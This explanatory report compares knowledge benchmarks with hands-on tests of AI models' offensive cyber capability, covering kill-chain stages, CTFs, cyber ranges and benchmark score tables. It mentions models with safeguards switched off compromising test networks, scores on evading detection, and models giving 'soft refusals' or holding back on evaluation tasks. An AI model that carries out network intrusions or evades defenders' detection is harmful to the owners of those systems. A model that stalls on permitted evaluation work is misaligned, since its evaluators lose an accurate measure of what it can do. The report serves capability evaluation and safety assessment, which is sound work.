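# Whether knowledge benchmarks underestimate what reasoning models can do in multi-stage cyberattacks

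## The question and the terms it depends on

Developers and governments test AI language models for hacking ability in two main ways. They ask a model questions about computer security, or they give it a computer system and see whether it can break in. The two methods can give very different results. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that four of the models they tested scored 87 to 89% on a set of security questions but solved between 10 and 31% of a set of practical hacking exercises.

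A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually multiple choice, that tests what a model can state or recognise about security. Applied capability is what the model achieves when it acts on a live system with tools. The question is whether knowledge benchmarks underestimate applied capability in attacks that take many linked steps, and whether they do so especially for models that reason at length before they act.

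Knowledge benchmarks can just as easily overestimate what models can do, and in 2025 that was the error that worried researchers. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues took their results as a warning against reading too much into good answers, writing that "Exploitation knowledge is not the same as being able to exploit". Models have since improved quickly at practical attacks, and as of December 2026 the leading ones complete whole simulated intrusions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into the institute's hardest test network in every completed run. The failures of 2024 and 2025, such as the unfinished attack chains in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no longer reflect what leading models can do. Neither does the conclusion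 of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by TechInformed, that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences".

### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker has to take to prepare and carry it out. In the best-known version, which has seven stages, the attacker studies the target, prepares a means of attack, delivers it, exploits a weakness to get in, installs software, sets up a channel for controlling it, and finally does whatever the intrusion was for, such as stealing data or locking files for ransom. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues use this version in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* to judge how much of a real attack existing tests cover.

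An attack can be divided more simply into getting in and what comes after. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the first part as finding services that an organisation exposes to the internet and exploiting a flaw in one of them to gain a foothold, a first machine on which the attacker can run commands. In the second part, post-exploitation, the attacker starts from that foothold, gains higher privileges, learns how the internal network fits together, and moves from machine to machine towards something valuable.

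Most of the work in a cyberattack probably comes after the break-in, although the break-in gets most of the public attention. Missotten and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the security company SmokeScreen, which estimated that attackers spend about 80% of their time moving between machines. That figure is old and comes from a single company. They also give a more recent figure, that the median intruder in 2024 spent 11 days inside a network before anyone noticed, which also suggests that much of the work comes after the break-in.

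A cyberattack is multi-stage, in the sense used here, when each stage depends on earlier ones. A password found on the first machine may be useful only on the ninth, so the attacker has to keep it and understand why it could matter later. Choosing an action because it makes a later, wanted action possible is called instrumental reasoning, and a long intrusion consists largely of it. Most of the actions achieve nothing in themselves, and many lead nowhere, so the attacker also has to recognize dead ends and go back.

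Knowledge benchmarks cover these subjects. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, has questions on the whole attack lifecycle, from studying a target to post-exploitation. But a wrong answer on a benchmark loses one mark and does not affect the next question, whereas a step in an intrusion can depend on the ones before it. A mistake at step 4 may make step 5 impossible, or it may do no harm if the attacker notices it and finds another way.

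### Reasoning models, agents and scaffolds

A language model produces text. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to work through a problem at length before it answers or acts. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes this as solving problems "by breaking them down into smaller steps".

Knowledge questions may underestimate reasoning models because extra deliberation does little to improve the answers. A model that has read the standard textbooks can pick the right answer out of four without much thought. Extra deliberation seems likely to help far more with planning an attack, interpreting an unexpected error message and deciding whether to abandon an approach. If so, reasoning training would raise applied capability a good deal and knowledge scores hardly at all.

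This is a hypothesis, and practitioners have reported experience that conflicts with it. According to Missotten and colleagues, the makers of XBOW, a commercial AI system for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), found long deliberation counterproductive. Penetration testing benefits from quick attempts and quick feedback, and a model that thinks for a long time before each command gets less of both.

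A model cannot attack anything on its own. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop where it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. An attack test always measures the model and scaffold together, and careful researchers report them together. For example, Liu and colleagues give their top score to "GPT-5.5 with Codex", a model and the coding scaffold it ran in. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that the match between model and scaffold could change results by up to a factor of 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time.

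Testers therefore have to work to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. This includes setting a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt. Knowledge benchmarks need little elicitation, because a model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong has usually had a fair chance at it. But an agent that fails to cross a network may have run out of budget or lacked a tool.

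### From questions to simulated networks

The tests can be ranked roughly from simple to demanding, and the field moved up that ranking in a few years. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, recalls that in 2023 most evaluations of AI hacking ability were still graded question-and-answer tests. These are inexpensive to run, easy to repeat, and can be very large. CyberMetric, the question set behind the 87 to 89% scores above, has about 10,000 items.

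Capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, are the next level up. They began as a competitive sport for human hackers. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable server, and a player solves the task by recovering it. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. Public competitions also record how long the first human team took to solve each task, which testers can use to measure difficulty. Cybench, on which the four models scored from 10 to 31%, consists of CTFs.

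CTFs require a model to act, but usually not through a long series of steps. Ghanem describes the typical set-up as a handful of software containers on a flat network, in which every machine can see every other. Nearly all of them run Linux, although Windows dominates company networks. There are few false trails, and rarely is anyone watching for intruders. CTFs also mostly leave out slow, methodical exploration because human players find it boring, but Ghanem thinks testers would learn most from it about how models compare with people. Scoring is all or nothing, so an agent that stops one command short of the flag gets zero, as does one that never started. Some testers therefore add intermediate checkpoints.

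The next type of test is the cyber range, a simulated network of many machines on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. Firewalls separate parts of the network, the machines run different operating systems, and a document on one may hold a clue about another. An agent has to explore, backtrack, and apply in one place what it learned in another. One range in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. Researchers use the term loosely, though. Several of the "cyber ranges" in the benchmark by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues are stand-alone practice machines from public training collections, so a score on those is closer to a CTF result.

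Ranges also leave out parts of an attack. Ghanem said in early 2025 that AISI's own ranges began after the attacker had gained some access, so they did not test the break-in. Uplift studies are a separate kind of test that measures how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. In these studies the human carries out the task, so the model's knowledge may matter more.

### Four meanings of "underestimate"

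The claim that knowledge benchmarks underestimate these models can mean at least four things. The answer can depend on the meaning, and the later sections test each one.

In the most literal sense, a benchmark underestimates a model if the level of its score is lower than the level of its applied capability. This is hard to check because a percentage of questions and a percentage of break-ins are different units. If a model scores 88% on the questions and 10% on the break-ins, that doesn't show that the questions overstate its ability, since someone could have written harder questions or easier exercises. Comparing the two requires a rule for predicting one from the other. Suppose that a reader sees a knowledge score K and expects a success rate of f(K) in real attacks. For that reader, the score underestimates the model if the actual rate is higher than f(K). But there is no agreed f. *Managing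 Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, a February 2026 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, still listed how to translate test performance into risk as an open question. Readers therefore use their own rules, which differ. Someone who took 88% to mean a competent hacker was too pessimistic about security in 2025, and anyone who concluded from that episode that models know a lot but can do little is likely to be too relaxed now.

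Discrimination is a separate matter, and easier to check. A test discriminates well if strong models score clearly higher than weak ones, whatever the scores are. The four models at the start of this section score about the same on CyberMetric but differ clearly on Cybench. When a test fails to discriminate, the cause is often a ceiling effect, the loss of information when most test-takers score near the maximum. Practical tests have ceilings too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests models for the large developers, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On AISI's hardest range, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. So a question-based test that fails to discriminate may only have become too easy, and the failure is not by itself evidence against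 the question format.

The same models also nearly tied on Irregular's challenges in evading detection, scoring 52% and 51%. Those scores are far below the ceiling, so the models may be about equally good at evading detection.

A score may also miss the trend, meaning growth over time. On AISI's 32-step range, with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A benchmark on which models already score 88% can't show a similar increase, because scores can rise by only 12 more points.

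Knowledge scores can also overstate progress by rising when applied capability does not. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier clearly beat its predecessor, Nova Pro, on security questions but made no matching gain on CTF tasks. The evaluators inferred that the added knowledge had not made the model better at carrying out attacks. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they scored both suites on a single response. The model was not working as an agent, since it could not try something and read the result, so an improvement in planning or recovery would have had little opportunity to appear.

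The last meaning concerns decisions based on the score. Large developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model passes a stated threshold. The Frontier Model Forum finds that the thresholds for hacking have converged on two conditions: the model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it can carry out an attack from end to end without a human. A score underestimates a model in this sense if it leads a developer to conclude that the model is below a threshold it has passed.

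Even a large error in the score may then do no harm if the model is far from the threshold either way or the developer relies on better tests, but a small error near the threshold may matter a great deal. The benchmark's relevance also depends on which threshold is being considered. The Forum counts specialist knowledge and help with troubleshooting as part of uplift to non-experts, so a knowledge benchmark has at least some bearing on that threshold. In Meta's framework, by contrast, the threshold is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice, and even a perfect score on CyberMetric would not show whether a model can do that.

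Neither better questions nor a switch to CTFs would solve the problem alone. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, published in July 2026, reported that static tests, including staged hacking challenges, no longer captured how the newest systems behave in realistic settings. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company had dismissed the public benchmarks as "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025, and that the next ones should measure longer attacks and the cost of running them.

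## What multiple-choice security tests measure

A multiple-choice security test gives a model a question and usually four possible answers, and a program compares the model's choice with an answer key. An easy question might look like this:

> Which of these follows the principle of least privilege?
>
> A. Every employee has an administrator account.
> B. Each account has only the access its user's work requires.
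> C. All employees change their passwords every month.
> D. The company keeps its backups in a second building.

The answer is B. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right, and the meaning of that score depends on who wrote the questions and what they asked about.

### Where the questions come from

Expert academics and consultants wrote WMDP-Cyber, the security part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They first worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions about what that attacker would need to know (Li, Pan et al., 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The writers deliberately left out sensitive material and asked about knowledge close to it, which is why the test is called a "proxy".

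The original version of WMDP-Cyber had 2,225 questions. About 65% concern finding weaknesses and preparing ways to exploit them, 8% concern post-exploitation, and only 21 questions concern studying the target. Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because the preparation is often the hardest part, and less skilled attackers can reuse the result once someone has packaged it. That is sensible, but if most of the work in an intrusion comes after the break-in, WMDP-Cyber mostly tests other skills. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the full benchmark's entry in a public collection of AI tests, lists 3,668 questions across biology, chemistry and security, down from 4,157. Project notes on Ecosyste.ms mention an April 2024 revision that removed some security questions.

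Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) built *CyberMetric* by splitting over 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers into chunks and having GPT-3.5 write ten questions about each. Other models and human reviewers then cut 11,000 questions down to 10,000. Smaller versions have 80, 500 and 2,000 questions. Only a tenth of the full set concerns penetration testing, while more than a third covers compliance, disaster recovery and official standards, so it resembles an exam for security managers more than one for hackers.

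SecEval has over 2,000 questions in nine subject areas, according to Sanz-Gómez and colleagues. Its makers used a language model to write questions from textbooks and technical documents. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face includes a question about designing secure storage for a phone, which is a defender's problem.

CTIBench covers cyber threat intelligence, the work of analysing attacks and the people behind them. Stanford AIMS Lab counts 5,483 items in it, of which about 2,500 are multiple-choice questions. In one of the other tasks, the model reads a description of a software flaw and names the matching category in a standard catalogue. In another, it estimates how severe a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the severity task as 1 − |predicted − true|/10. A program that always answered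 7 would therefore get at least 70% on any flaw with a true severity of 4 or more, so 85% on severity is much less impressive than 85% on four-option questions.

Testers also differ in how much they let a model think. Li and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. A reasoning model can't reason under those conditions, because it writes nothing before answering. Yang and colleagues let the model write at length and graded only the last line. Of the two methods, only the second can show whether deliberation helps with knowledge questions.

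### What a score of 88% means

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If it knows a fraction p of the answers, its expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives:

p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing on four-option questions lowers a score of 88% to (0.88 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.84, or 84%. The correction is larger for lower scores. Zephyr-7B, a small open model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 42.9% on WMDP-Cyber, which corrects to 24%.

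The formula's assumption is crude, because a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts some of those guesses as knowledge. The formula also needs a different chance level for questions that can have several right answers, all of which the model must select, as in part of SecEval. With four options there are 15 possible selections, so blind guessing succeeds less than 7% of the time. On CyberSOCEval, a benchmark for defenders, it succeeds less than 2% of the time, according to SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*.

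Wrong answer keys limit the top score. Tihanyi and colleagues found questions that had two correct answers, referred to a missing table, or had outdated answers. They also found errors in some reputable sources. After more than 200 hours of expert checking, they estimated that 2 to 3% of the 10,000 questions still had such problems. A model that knew everything would therefore score roughly 97 or 98%, and a higher score would suggest that it had memorised the key.

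Some of the remaining errors in the answer key probably favour the models. In the full set, the experts concentrated on questions where GPT-4, GPT-4o or a Mistral model disagreed with the key, so they had no reason to check a wrong answer that all three models shared with it. The 80- and 500-question versions should have fewer errors, because experts checked every answer in them.

Leaked questions can also raise scores. Most of these benchmarks are public, so developers may unintentionally train a model on them, and the model may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Yang and colleagues partly tested for this by rebuilding CTIBench's flaw-matching task with recent entries unlikely to be in the models' training data. All 17 models in their results scored lower on the new version, with drops ranging from 2.7 points for GPT-5 to 11.5 points for a small security model. Some of the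 original score probably came from familiarity with the questions, although the new ones also drew on an additional source and may just be harder.

The ceiling effect is the most serious problem for comparing recent models. GPT-4o scored 88.9% on the full CyberMetric set in 2024, and the four models that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested a year later did no better. On the 2,000-question version, Yang and colleagues got 90.3% from Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, and 94.1% from GPT-5. These two very different models scored less than four points apart, so the test leaves little room to distinguish between recent models.

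Comparisons with people can mislead too. Tihanyi and colleagues gave the 80-question version to 30 volunteers, two of whom they disqualified for using GPT-3.5. The experienced participants averaged 72%, and the best scored 89%. GPT-4o scored 96% but made almost no progress on AISI's simulated corporate network.

### MITRE's OCCULT study

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, tried to build a more informative test. In spring 2024 it began work on OCCULT, a framework for testing the offensive abilities of language models. Marissa Dotter, a member of the team, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that models trained for hacking were appearing but there were few tests of what they could do. Most existing tests were one-off exercises or covered a narrow task.

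In their conference slides *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) gave the then-current answer to whether a given model was a threat as "No…. Well maybe but probably not." They complained that defenders could hardly interpret published results because testers did not tie them to realistic operations. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes the team's view that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient". An attacker also has to perceive the surroundings, combine information and use tools.

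The OCCULT framework classifies each test by the attack skill it covers, how much reasoning it needs, and whether the model advises a human, works alongside other software, or acts alone. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) tried the framework out with three benchmarks.

The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) consists of multiple-choice questions that a specialist in simulated attacks wrote around a continuing scenario. Its first scenario covers all 14 categories of attacker behaviour in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques. Details such as user names and network addresses change from run to run, so a model can't rely on a memorised answer.

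In February 2025 Kouremetis and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first to pass 90% on TACTL. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, DeepSeek-R1 answered all 30 questions correctly in a short version of the test and scored 91.8% on a longer one with 183 questions, where GPT-4o scored 85.2%. The difference of 12 questions is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but not large. The result also shows less about reasoning than it might seem to, because the team's slides rate the reasoning that TACTL requires as low.

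Another benchmark uses BloodHound, a program that maps how accounts and permissions in a company network connect. Researchers generated artificial company directories and ran 12 of BloodHound's standard searches on them. They then gave each model the same data as text, about 32,000 tokens per search, and checked how closely its findings matched BloodHound's. Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, found 52.5% of the high-value targets, according to Cyber Security News. The model has to work through unfamiliar data rather than recall a fact, but it still receives all the data at once, and its answers have no effect on the directory.

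CyberLayer, the remaining benchmark, lets the model act in simulated networks. It varies their layouts, users, files and firewall rules, and offers more than 60 actions based on real tools. In the example on the 2024 slides, a model had to get from one machine to another without guidance. The team ran this test 15 times per model and counted the actions each model took. CyberLayer also records the traces that an attacker leaves for defenders to find. Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1-70B needed 8 actions and left 32 traces, while Cohere's Command R+ needed 34 actions and left 200 traces. A question-based test doesn't measure how efficiently and quietly a model uses a technique, and two models that know the same technique can differ greatly in both.

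The simulation still covered only one stage of an attack, moving between two machines. The CyberLayer gains that Kouremetis and colleagues highlight are for the Llama and Mixtral model families, not DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell from them whether the model with the best answers was also the best attacker.

### What a single question cannot contain

Security work rarely arrives as a choice between four answers, as Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *CyberThreat-Eval*, point out about human analysts. Take the question about least privilege again. Someone who knows the principle can exploit a violation only after finding an account that breaks it, and the search involves several things that a single answered question leaves out:

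- The surroundings are unknown. The question supplies every fact needed to answer it, whereas an attacker has to discover which accounts exist and which of them matter.
- Each action brings feedback. A command may return a result, an error or nothing at all, and the next choice depends on which.
- The state of the network changes, partly because of what the attacker does. An account that worked an hour ago may now be locked.
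- Errors are not final. A wrong answer stays wrong, but an agent can diagnose a failed command and try another way.
- Actions depend on their order. Finding the right account is useless until the attacker can reach a machine that accepts it.

A question writer can describe any of these situations, for example by quoting an error message and asking what it means. But the writer has already decided that the message matters and reduced the possible responses to four. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly argues that isolated tasks in general miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and the dependencies between its parts.

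These omissions bias the score in different directions. An unfamiliar environment and steps that depend on each other make an attack harder than the questions, so a good score can overstate what a model will achieve. Feedback and the chance to recover make an attack easier, because an agent that picks the wrong command half the time may still succeed. I expect the first effect to dominate for models that plan poorly and the second to grow as models get better at noticing their mistakes, but we can't test this with the questions alone.

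### Why testers still use them

Knowledge benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they need almost no preparation. For example, Inspect Evals can start the WMDP-Cyber test with one command. These benchmarks are also safe to run, because the model only picks a letter and can't damage a machine or escape into another network.

Multiple-choice tests are most useful for detecting missing knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. They used the benchmark this way to test a method for removing hazardous knowledge, which lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9%, about what guessing would produce.

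This argument is weaker for agents than for chatbots. An agent with internet access can look up facts it doesn't know, and many tools come with their own documentation. So a low closed-book score may underestimate what a capable agent can do, particularly when the missing knowledge is a detail the agent could find in a manual.

### Harder questions

Researchers have responded to the ceiling effect by asking about rarer knowledge. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, collected 437 questions from websites where people share material for professional certification exams, then reviewed the answer keys by hand. They compared the models' scores with 80%, a typical passing score. The top models passed on general networking questions from Cisco exams, but the best model scored only 62.4% on questions about configuring one vendor's security products.

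CyberCertBench does spread out the scores again, at least for the models that Keppler and colleagues tested, the newest of which were over a year old by December 2026. Some of the finer comparisons are fragile. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the section on a formal standard for industrial systems, with 81%. That section has 53 questions, and one more mistake would have put the model below 80%. The questions also came from public websites, so models could have seen them in training. A harder question about a vendor's product mainly tests a rarer fact, which an agent can look up.

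CTI-Reasoning consists of 200 expert-selected questions about documented weaknesses and attack patterns. Yang and colleagues, who built it, classify 96% of the questions as requiring reasoning rather than recall. One sample question asks what could explain a successful attack on mobile devices with strong physical protection. GPT-5 scored 64.3%, or 52% after correction for guessing.

It is less clear that CTI-Reasoning measures the kind of reasoning that reasoning models are trained to do. GPT-4.1, which does not deliberate at length before answering, scored 59.6%, well above the 47.9% of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Yang and colleagues also trained their own model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and its CTI-Reasoning score fell from 44.0% to 41.1%. That is a difference of about six questions and could easily be chance. A model taking the test also receives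 a complete description and four options. It may have to make several inferences to choose an answer, but it never has to act on an inference and find out that it was wrong.

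## The same models on knowledge questions and on practical tasks

Only a few studies have given the same models both security questions and practical hacking tasks, and in all of them the models did much better on the questions. These studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their results no longer show what AI can do. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the most capable models solve nearly all CTF tasks of medium to hard difficulty. But the older studies are still the most direct evidence on how the two kinds of score relate.

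### From recognising an answer to using it

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) built CTFKnow to measure what a model knows about capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks separately from how well it solves them. They collected 1,084 write-ups by competitors explaining how they solved a task, then had GPT-4 extract the technical lessons and turn them into multiple-choice questions. A DeepSeek model filtered out faulty questions, leaving 1,996. They then made an open-ended version of each question by deleting the options and changing "which of the below" to "what".

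Five models took both versions, and five undergraduate CTF players answered a sample of each:

| | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.5 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2 | 35.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2 | 30.4 |
| Human players | 63.3 | 32.7 |

Lucky guesses explain little of the drop, since correcting for them lowers GPT-4o's multiple-choice score only to about 84%. Strict grading probably explains more. GPT-4 Turbo graded the open-ended answers and had to reject any that did not have exactly the same effect as the reference answer. A question with one right answer among four options may have several when the options are removed, so the grader may have rejected some workable answers.

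Removing the answer options also separated models that had scored similarly. Llama-3-70B was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on multiple choice but 15 points behind it on the open-ended version. So the four options caused at least part of the failure to tell models apart, and removing them fixes that part without adding practical tasks.

For the practical tests, Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, which come from picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. Using the benchmark's basic command line, the model solved 39 tasks. In another 9, it identified the right weakness but could not exploit it. In the remaining 52, it did not identify the right weakness, although it had correctly answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions about such weaknesses.

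The team then built an agent called CTFAgent, which gave the same model a store of notes from the write-ups and a better working environment. The software searched the notes for anything resembling the code or idea the model was working on. The environment added live connections to the target, stronger analysis tools and hints about using them. The notes alone raised the number of solved tasks from 39 to 61, the environment alone raised it to 59, and both together raised it to 73.

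The gain from the notes suggests that GPT-4 Turbo could often recognise a technique in a list but did not think of it when facing a real program. However, the notes came from past competitions and may have covered a few of the test tasks. The gain from the environment is harder to reconcile with a fixed relation between knowledge and performance, because the model solved 20 more tasks without any notes. With the same knowledge score of 86%, it solved 39, 59, 61 or 73 of the same 100 tasks, depending on the setup. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* also finds that, in every benchmark it covers, adding agent software to a model made more difference than moving to the next generation of models.

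Many of the failures logged in earlier studies were mundane. Ji and colleagues found that some agents lacked a common Python library and could not install it, while others wrote a complete script and then failed to debug it. A multiple-choice question about cryptography doesn't test whether a model can install a library or debug a script.

An early reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 11 of the 27 tasks that CTFAgent had failed with GPT-4 Turbo. But o1-preview was not tested on the CTFKnow questions, so there is no way to tell whether a knowledge score would have predicted the improvement.

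*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) overstates the gap in the CTFKnow result. It reports that GPT-4o scored 87.83% on the questions and solved 19.5% of CTF tasks, or 36.5% with retrieved notes. The two lower figures are not in the original paper, and apparently come from dividing the 39 and 73 solved tasks by 200, although InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks. The model was also GPT-4 Turbo, not GPT-4o. The correct scores are 86% on the questions and 39% on the tasks, a difference of 47 points rather than 68.

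### Whether the two tests rank models alike

A large gap between scores on knowledge questions and practical tasks would matter less if the models that did best on the questions also did best on the tasks, because readers could still use the questions to decide which models to worry about. Two studies can be used to check this, although each reports both scores for only four models.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested eight models in all. These are the four with results on both sides, all in percent:

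| | SecEval | CTIBench, multiple choice | CTIBench, flaw matching | CyberMetric | Cybench | Practice machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alias1 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 89 | 31 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 73 | 61 | 87 | 28 | 60 |
| alias0 | 78 | 75 | 74 | 88 | 14 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71 | 67 | 63 | 88 | 10 | – |

The comparison leaves out some important models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best Cybench score, 46%, but no knowledge scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88% on CyberMetric, but the table has no Cybench score for it.

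The study also has a conflict of interest. It comes from the company Alias Robotics, which makes the scaffold that ran the models on Cybench. The company also makes half of the models tested, alias0 and alias1, the second of which was built for stronger reasoning. But the main result doesn't depend on those two models. GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many Cybench tasks as Qwen3-32B, although it scored one point lower on CyberMetric.

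The Cybench scores are much less precise than the CyberMetric scores. CyberMetric has 4,500 questions, so each score has a standard error of only about half a point. The study gives Cybench's size as 35 tasks in one place and 38 in another, so a single task is worth nearly three points. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B differ by six or seven tasks, or about two standard errors, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. GPT-5 and alias1 differ by a single task, which could be chance.

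CyberMetric fails to separate these models partly because their scores are near its ceiling, but the other knowledge tests left plenty of room for higher scores and were not clearly better at separating them. The model with the best SecEval score, alias0, came third of four on Cybench.

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1, when one score falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Calculated from the table, the correlation with Cybench is 0.12 for CyberMetric, 0.48 for CTIBench's multiple-choice questions and −0.40 for SecEval. These values are very unreliable because they come from only four models. The standard 95% confidence interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.95 to 0.97, almost the full possible range.

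Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows a different pattern. Before releasing Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, Meta compared it with three open models from 2025. All four answered the WMDP-Cyber questions and then attempted three kinds of practical task using only a Bash shell and a Python shell. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded.

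| | WMDP-Cyber (%) | Cybench (of 40) | Program exploits (of 12) | Hack The Box machines (of 10) | Hack The Box steps, average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 53.7 |
| CWM | 63.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 41.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 41.9 |

Here the knowledge test did separate the models, since the confidence intervals of the top two don't overlap with those of the bottom two. But the order is almost exactly reversed on Cybench. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the knowledge test and solved the fewest tasks, while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest and solved the most. It did so even though Meta noticed several "soft refusals", in which the model offered general advice about a task without attempting it.

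A clear nine-point lead on the knowledge questions brought no visible advantage on Cybench. The correlation across the four models is −0.79, but the top and bottom Cybench scores differ by only four tasks out of 40, about one standard error, which is too little to conclude that knowledge makes models worse at hacking. Meta describes the results as relatively similar. There was no visible advantage on the program exploits either, but each model succeeded only once or twice, too few times to reveal much of a difference.

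By contrast, the step scores on Hack The Box, a training platform with vulnerable machines, follow the knowledge scores closely, with a correlation of 0.96. This is based on only four models, but the design of the test offers a plausible reason. Meta told the agent what kinds of weakness each machine had and which intermediate steps to complete. When an agent failed a step, it received the correct result and went on to the next one. An early mistake therefore did not spoil the later steps, and the agent did not have to work out what to do next. This makes an attack something like a series of practical exam questions, so it makes sense that a knowledge test would predict the score. Even with this help, no model fully took over any of the ten machines.

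If this pattern held in a larger sample, it would indicate that knowledge benchmarks predict how well a model carries out a step someone else has chosen, but are little help in predicting whether it can find the steps itself.

### More knowledge in a new version

Different models vary in many ways besides knowledge, so comparing two versions of one model is helpful. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* compares Nova Premier with Nova Pro on a pooled set of public security questions and on 40 public CTF tasks. As described earlier, Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on the questions but made no matching gain on the tasks.

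The sample was too small to rule out a moderate improvement. If both models solved around 20% of the 40 tasks, the difference would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a true gain of five or even ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The evaluators describe six attempts by Nova Premier at Cybench tasks. It solved a simple one that required unpacking a compressed program and running it. In the other five, it described a sensible approach but never produced the flag. On a cryptographic puzzle, it worked out that it could rebuild a damaged key from the remaining parts but did not do the calculation.

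The model seems to know more than it can do in practice, but the safeguards make this hard to confirm. Amazon's content filters stopped one of the five attempts, and the evaluators suspected that safety training had made the model hold back in the others. They may be right, but a model that can't finish a task and one that declines to can produce very similar transcripts. A run with the safeguards off would have helped to tell them apart. Without one, the solve rate measures a mixture of ability and willingness, while a multiple-choice question gives a model much less reason to refuse.

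The transcripts also give reason to doubt that scoring "a single response" kept Nova Premier from working as an agent. In the successful attempt, it ran one command, learned from the output that the program was compressed, and chose the next command accordingly. If "a single response" means one attempt rather than one message, the model did work as an agent, and its lack of improvement is better evidence than it first appears.

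In biology and chemistry, the same evaluation found nearly the opposite. Nova Premier beat Nova Pro by only two points on the WMDP biology questions and three on the chemistry questions. But the score rose from 34% to 48% on questions about finding the error in a laboratory procedure, and from 10% to 23% on a test with longer written answers about such errors. Although these are written tests rather than laboratory work, the WMDP scores alone would have understated how much the new version had improved. Even within one model, knowledge scores can evidently lag behind other abilities as well as lead them.

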